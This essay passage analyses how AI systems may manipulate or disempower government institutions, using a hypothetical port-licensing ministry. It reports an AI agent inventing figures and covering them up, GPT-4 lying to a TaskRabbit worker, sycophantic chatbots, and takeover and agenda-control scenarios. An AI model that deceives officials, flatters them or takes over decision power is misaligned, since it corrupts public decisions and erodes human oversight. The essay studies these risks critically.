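A manipulator is harder to identify when no person wants the deception. Suppose the firm tells an AI agent to win the licence, and the agent makes up accident figures although nobody told it to lie. By List and Pettit's definition, the software may well be an agent. To manipulate the ministry, it must also aim to mislead, and changes in its output can be evidence of that aim. If an official finds the real figures and the agent invents an explanation for them, it is adjusting to keep her mistaken, much as List and Pettit's robot adjusts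 to keep bottles upright. If it merely repeats an error from its training data, it has misinformed her without manipulating her.

In a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, its model GPT-4 tried to get a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight. This false answer addressed the worker's specific suspicion, so it looks like deception in pursuit of an aim, although a human tester helped set up the exchange.

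Much of AI's influence on governments involves no deceiver of either kind.

### When nobody intends the effect

Before Kenya's 2022 general election, researchers at the Mozilla Foundation found more than 130 TikTok videos containing ethnic hate speech and other inflammatory material. The videos had over 4 million views, partly because TikTok's software recommended them. In *Algorithmic Foreign Influence*, Toma (2025) stresses that the researchers found no foreign order to promote the videos, only software trained abroad to keep people watching.

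He proposes a new legal category for such cases, "algorithmic foreign influence," which applies when systems trained, hosted or governed abroad measurably affect a country's political discourse, civic expression or cultural and linguistic visibility without direct foreign intent. Developers, hosts or deployers would have to disclose and assess these effects.

Most accounts of manipulation require intent, but Toma instead requires an effect across a border. He compares this to environmental law, which can make a company pay for pollution that it neither intended nor carelessly caused. The comparison works best where we can measure the pollution. View counts measure how often people watched the videos, but not how the videos changed anyone's vote, let alone a decision of the Kenyan government. The case also involves intent, since people made the videos and some of them presumably wanted to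 stir up hatred. If a Kenyan company had built the same software, its effects would fall outside Toma's category, even though Kenya's voters would be no better off.

An example closer to the work of a ministry is a chatbot that agrees with whoever is asking. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues explain that when nobody can check what is true, this training rewards answers that seem helpful, which often means accepting the user's premise. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

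Suppose the transport minister asks such a chatbot whether her port plan is sound, and it says yes. Nobody at the developer wanted to influence port policy, but training selected for answers that people like, whether or not they are true, so the answer isn't a random error. If the developer knows this and leaves the flattery in because users come back, it fits Klenk's account of manipulators as indifferent to giving reasons. However, the developer wants another subscription from the minister, and the damage to the port decision is a side effect. If the developer has honestly tried to remove the flattery and failed, even Klenk's account doesn't apply.

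Asking what the training selected for would therefore be more useful than asking what anyone intended. If the training favoured agreement over truth, the ministry has the same reason to distrust the chatbot as to distrust a flatterer. The developer then has a duty to test for the fault and warn customers, and we can say so without accusing it of manipulating the ministry.

### When officials choose the tool

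Nobody at the ministry knew who was paying the consultant, whereas a ministry that buys an AI assistant signs a contract and can often read the rules the developer has published for the model. Manipulation normally works on people without their permission, and officials who buy an assistant this way seem to have given permission.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that governments that buy AI models may have consented to less than it seems. Developers write a document, sometimes called a constitution, that sets out how a model should behave, so a government that buys the model also gets the developer's values. A state that loses access to computer chips or cloud services knows that somebody is putting pressure on it, but it may never notice the values built into a product. They acknowledge that buyers can often customise a model, and that developers revise their constitutions under political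 and commercial pressure. They worry about default settings, which matter most in offices that lack the skill or the mandate to change them.

Suppose the ministry's assistant always compares bids on cost first, because its developer thought most customers would want that. The panel spends the morning on cost and doesn't discuss safety until just before the meeting ends. The panel agreed to use the assistant, but it never decided that cost mattered most.

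Instead of asking only whether the target gave permission, we can ask whether someone with the authority to hand over this particular power did so knowingly and can still take it back. Ecuador's open adoption of the US dollar passes this test. The ministry fails it if it doesn't know that the assistant sets its priorities, or if it can no longer process bids without the supplier. It may also have lacked the authority to hand over the power. If parliament told the panel to weigh the safety records itself, the panel can't let a supplier do it, even if its members are willing.

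The requirement that the ministry can take the power back is close to the republican objection to domination, and it can go unmet even if nobody has done wrong. It also suggests a partial remedy, which is for governments to run models themselves. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, so a government with enough computing power can run and adapt such a model. But the government would still need chips from a few manufacturers, and according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, institutions tend to buy the product that comes with a support contract. Somebody would also have to decide whose values the adapted model should reflect.

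### When many offices use the same model

Suppose the transport ministry, the safety regulator and the audit office each ask the same chatbot whether a firm's plan to dredge the harbour is safe. Each gets a sensible answer, and none reasons worse than before. So Raz's condition for manipulation, that the influence distorts how the target reaches decisions, does not seem to be met for any of the offices.

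But the state as a whole has lost a safeguard it relied on, because its offices no longer check one another. Suppose each of the three offices would overlook a dangerous plan one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority would then overlook it in fewer than 3 cases out of 100. If all three instead accept the answer of one model that is wrong one time in ten, they will all overlook the plan in 10 cases out of 100. To detect this problem, we have to look for distortion in the whole group's procedure. Writers on emergent manipulation look for the same thing, but in this case nobody is manipulating anyone.

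Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research in which language models produced less varied ideas than people did, and an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated model moved towards its opinions. They expect that decision-makers will hear fewer ways of describing a problem, but not that AI will convert everyone to one ideology.

People who worry about officials relying on the same chatbots accept that some standardisation is useful, and that governments have always shared sources, such as the census that every ministry uses. But statisticians publish how they conduct a census, so critics can challenge it in public. Officials consult chatbots in private, so nobody may notice if three offices receive the same slanted answer.

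A shared model is also a convenient target for a real manipulator. The shipping firm can mislead all three offices by corrupting that one source, instead of having to deceive three sets of officials.

### When each delegation is reasonable

Suppose the ministry lets software sort its post, then summarise the bids, then score them, then recommend a winner. Each step saves time and does well in trials. Five years later, officials sign off on whichever bid the software recommends. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says that thousands or millions of reasonable decisions like these can add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything.

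This case involves no deceptive or distorting act. The three measures in *Safety* were also dangerous only in combination, but they all went to one committee, whereas a ministry may delegate its work piece by piece over many years without ever discussing how much it has delegated overall.

In a model described by MIT, people can end up worse off as a group by each doing what benefits them individually. When AI gives them good answers, they put less effort into learning for themselves, and that effort is what maintains the knowledge everyone shares. In the model, modestly accurate AI can leave society better off, but very accurate AI leaves it worse off, and there can be a tipping point. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that any ministry is near such a point.

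If no single act is at fault, we need a running total of how much people have handed over.

### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory to propose such a measure. A decisive coalition is a set of participants whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The measure would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

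They describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a role in the decision. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

In an example not taken from their report, a port board has five seats and decides by majority. Any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three members from five. The table shows what happens as seats pass to AI systems.

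| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members, humans still hold most of the seats, but only one of the ten minimal coalitions is all human, so the three humans must be unanimous to settle anything without an AI member's vote. The first AI seat caused most of this change by reducing the number of all-human coalitions from ten to four.

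If the two AI members run on the same model and always vote together, they have even more power than the table suggests. Whenever the three humans disagree, the side the AI members join wins, by either four votes to one or three to two.

The other pathways change the count differently. Suppose the government abolishes two of the five seats and gives their work to software that has no vote. The remaining coalitions are all human, but a minimal coalition now needs only two members to settle a question, down from three.

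Agenda control is harder to detect. If the board keeps five human members but software decides which bids they see, all ten coalitions of three still appear to be all human. But if we count the software as a participant, every coalition that can approve a bid includes the software as well as three humans, so none is all human. The count therefore depends on whether the person doing it notices the software. Boudreaux calls this pathway practically invisible because people don't know about the options they never see.

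### The terminal state and what the model leaves out

Moon and Boudreaux's model has a terminal state, which they define as "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". They recommend monitoring how far an institution is from this state.

This condition measures how concentrated power is, so we also need to know who is in the coalition to tell whether humans have lost power. Five people who can act only unanimously meet the condition, because they form a single minimal coalition whatever the question, but they have lost nothing to AI. Five AI systems that decide by majority don't meet it, because they have ten minimal coalitions, even though no human has any say.

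Boudreaux told RAND that in the terminal state AI systems are in control, and he gave three reasons why people might be unable to reverse it. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The last two reasons don't depend on who has a vote, so they could also apply to a board of five humans who have forgotten how to read a bid.

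The three metrics also don't indicate why the members of a coalition agreed. The port panel had the same three minimal coalitions of two civil servants before and after the consultant deceived it, so the count misses the plainest case of manipulation. It also can't distinguish an official who studies the file from one who copies a chatbot's recommendation, or an AI member that the humans can dismiss from one they can't. The count is most useful for detecting a gradual transfer of formal power, because it doesn't require anyone to identify who is responsible first.

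### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a similar decline across whole societies. They argue that people have kept influence over the economy, culture and the state partly because these systems needed them. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, work and serve in the army. If AI takes over enough of these tasks, governments will have less reason to listen to citizens. They say this could happen through "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", without anyone planning it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent causing it.

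Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the process to what happens in states funded by oil revenue instead of broad taxation, which tend to be less accountable to their people. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so a state's existing institutions also matter.

An electorate can lose power without being manipulated. The transport ministry could read accurate papers, follow its own rules and carry out its decisions, yet pay less attention each year to what dockworkers think. It would keep its collective agency even as citizens lost their influence over it.

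Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can decide whether to go through. California's bill on AI in public comments, which followed the vote on gas heaters, is a small example of resistance. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer a related objection by saying that societies may have years to adapt instead of the decades they had in the past, and that AI may weaken the institutions that would have to respond. There is little evidence yet about whether the harmful feedback or society's response to it is faster.

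Jedlička's point also affects how we should describe the decline. It is partly the citizens' choice if they can see what they are losing and accept it for convenience, but it is more like a takeover if it takes away their ability to notice it.

### Damaged channels and crossed boundaries

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues study risks to "collective self-determination", by which they mean a society's capacity to form shared judgements about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. They divide the work of institutions into input, processing and feedback. Citizens send in demands and information, officials turn these into decisions, and institutions explain the decisions so that citizens can challenge them. AI can damage any of these stages or the links between them.

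In one hypothetical case, a public comment system checks everyone's identity, so each letter comes from a real person, but AI has helped write nearly all of them. Officials can no longer take a long, careful letter as a sign that its writer knows and cares about the subject. No letter is fraudulent, but officials misread what the public wants.

Of the accounts that don't require intent, this one is closest to Raz, because it locates the fault in how an institution decides. It also lets an investigator identify what has gone wrong at a particular agency, which is hard to do with a forecast about a whole society. But the definition is so broad that it would also cover a long postal strike, which weakens the link between citizens and officials.

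Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, took a more abstract approach in 2022. He argued that discussions of ethics and AI safety had neglected boundaries, such as a cell's membrane or the border of a country. He divides the world into the interior of a system (V), its environment (E), and a boundary with a passive part (P), which takes things in, and an active part (A), which acts on the outside. For a ministry, V could be the panel's deliberations, P its inbox and A its signed orders. Roughly, Critch measures infiltration by the quantity

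I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

where the marks on V′ and A′ refer to the next moment. This is the information that the environment gives us about what the ministry will do next, beyond what we can already learn from the ministry and its inbox. If it is zero, the outside world affects the ministry only through the inbox. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has suggested that respect for such boundaries could be part of the safety specification for powerful AI, because it may be easier to define than human values.

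This measure does not require a manipulator. It would detect a supplier who changes the ministry's assistant overnight, because the change affects the panel's deliberations without passing through the inbox. But it would not count the consultant's doctored briefing as infiltration, because the briefing did pass through the inbox. An update the ministry requested would also count as infiltration unless we added a condition about consent, and we would then have to ask again who was entitled to give it.

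### Is every kind of dependence manipulation?

One objection to these accounts is that they stretch "manipulation" to cover anything a government depends on. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published figures that linked high public debt to slow growth, and politicians in several countries cited the figures in support of spending cuts. In 2013 other researchers found that a spreadsheet error had left five countries out of a key calculation. The error may have influenced governments, but few people would say that the economists or the spreadsheet manipulated them. If any effect on a government's decisions counts as manipulation, the term no longer distinguishes mistakes from lies.

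The distinction matters because a state that has been lied to may have grounds to retaliate. A ruler who wants to silence foreign media would also welcome a category of foreign influence that requires no proof of intent. Toma recognises that governments may overreact with blanket bans, and he would put duties on platforms instead of restricting what people say. But officials would still have to decide which foreign systems distort their country's politics.

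Most of these writers can reply that they never called such influence manipulation. Kulveit and colleagues write about disempowerment, and Moon and Boudreaux about the erosion of agency. The objection applies more strongly to Toma, because he wants the law to treat algorithmic influence as a form of foreign interference. They can all add that a ministry can lose control of port policy without anyone intending to take it away.

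That reply justifies protecting the ministry, but not the wider use of the word "manipulation". A company may have to pay for a chemical leak it could not have prevented, but we don't say it poisoned anyone on purpose. Similarly, because a government's decisions ought to be its own, it can require suppliers to test their products and keep records without accusing them of manipulation.

Unintended influence can become manipulation later, though. Suppose the shipping firm discovers that the ministry's assistant favours large companies, then pays the supplier not to correct the fault. The firm didn't create the bias, but it is using it to get a licence without caring whether the assistant gives the panel any good reason to grant one.

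### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons". The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause someone significant harm.

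The words "or the effect" mean that nobody has to intend the distortion, and under the Act's preamble, nobody has to intend the harm either. But the technique must still be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and it is unclear whether flattery that a chatbot learned by accident meets that condition.

It is also unclear what counts as a group. The term could mean several individuals, such as the three civil servants on the port panel, or an organised body, such as the ministry. One argument for including the ministry is that it takes decisions that no official takes alone. Another is that the ban on manipulation refers to "a person", which in law can include a company or a public body, while a neighbouring ban, on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, refers to "a natural person", which means a human being.

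However, where the Act covers legal persons and public authorities, it mentions them explicitly, as in its definitions of who provides or deploys an AI system. The preamble explains the ban on manipulation in terms of human behaviour, autonomy and free choice, and its main examples of harm concern health and finances. A court would therefore probably read "a group of persons" as a number of human beings. The ban would still benefit the ministry indirectly by protecting its officials while they do its work.

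Even if a court held that Article 5 covers institutions, it would not protect their control of their own decisions as such. Suppose the deceivers in the port cases had used AI. In Same Result, the panel would have licensed the firm anyway, so the deception didn't change the decision. In Better Port, the forged figures led to a safer port and probably harmed nobody significantly. In Bought Chair, the panel members had accurate papers and knew about the payment, so nothing impaired their ability to make an informed decision.

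The wider reading would matter more for a campaign that barely affects any one voter but changes the result of an election. Such a campaign may not appreciably impair any individual's ability to decide, though someone could argue that it impairs the electorate's. Some of the most serious operations might fall outside the Act under either reading, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

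Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the Act and similar frameworks still focus largely on individual harms and specific uses. The Act's rules on high-risk systems come closer to protecting institutions. They cover AI intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, and providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them. According to the preamble, AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it.

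### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The right minimum depends on the voting rule. On the five-seat board with two AI members, requiring at least one human in every coalition changes nothing, because any three members include a human. Requiring at least two would stop the AI members from winning with only one human's support, as they can in three of the ten possible three-member majorities.

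An official who approves every AI recommendation still satisfies a rule that requires human approval. Boudreaux suggests measuring how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. But a drop in overrides could mean either that the software has improved or that officials have stopped checking. Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. A ministry could test its officials in a similar way by putting deliberately bad recommendations into test files.

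Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The ministry could test this by awarding a few licences each year without the software.

Kulveit and colleagues regard most limits on AI's influence as stopgaps, because keeping people involved becomes more expensive as AI improves, and competitors who leave people out will get ahead. This problem is serious for companies and armies but less serious for a licensing panel, since a port that needs a license can't apply to a faster ministry instead.

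Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that offices sharing a model buy from several suppliers, run models in parallel and compare their answers. If two models disagree about the dredging plan, somebody should review it, but agreement is weaker evidence that the plan is safe, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

They also want institutions to record what an AI system received, which version they used and which sources it consulted. If released, these records would give researchers like AlgorithmWatch real prompts to test. An AI system's account of its reasoning may not match how it arrived at an answer, so officials should be able to test the effect of changing one input, for example by removing a bidder's name and checking whether its score falls. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* adds that AI-mediated decisions should remain under identifiable human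 authority and be open to challenge. Citizens could then hold an official responsible, but this is fair to her only if she has the time and means to check what she signs.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose dealing with gradual delegation by setting thresholds that trigger new duties. A court that moved from using AI for research memos to using it for bail recommendations would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, and provide human approval and a route of appeal. Someone would then have to explicitly decide on a change the court might otherwise drift into. Clerks could still blur the line between the two uses by asking for a memo that ends with a suggested bail amount.

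None of these measures stops a person from lying to officials, and human participation does little against a video caller with a convincing fake face. But random selection can make it hard to fill a meeting with invented people. In 2024 Taiwan brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms to discuss fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. Its parliament then passed a law against them, and according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. This drop is evidence about the law's effect, but it doesn't show how well the assembly would have resisted manipulation. An AI system combined the citizens' proposals on the same day, so anyone who controlled that system could have influenced which proposals lawmakers saw.
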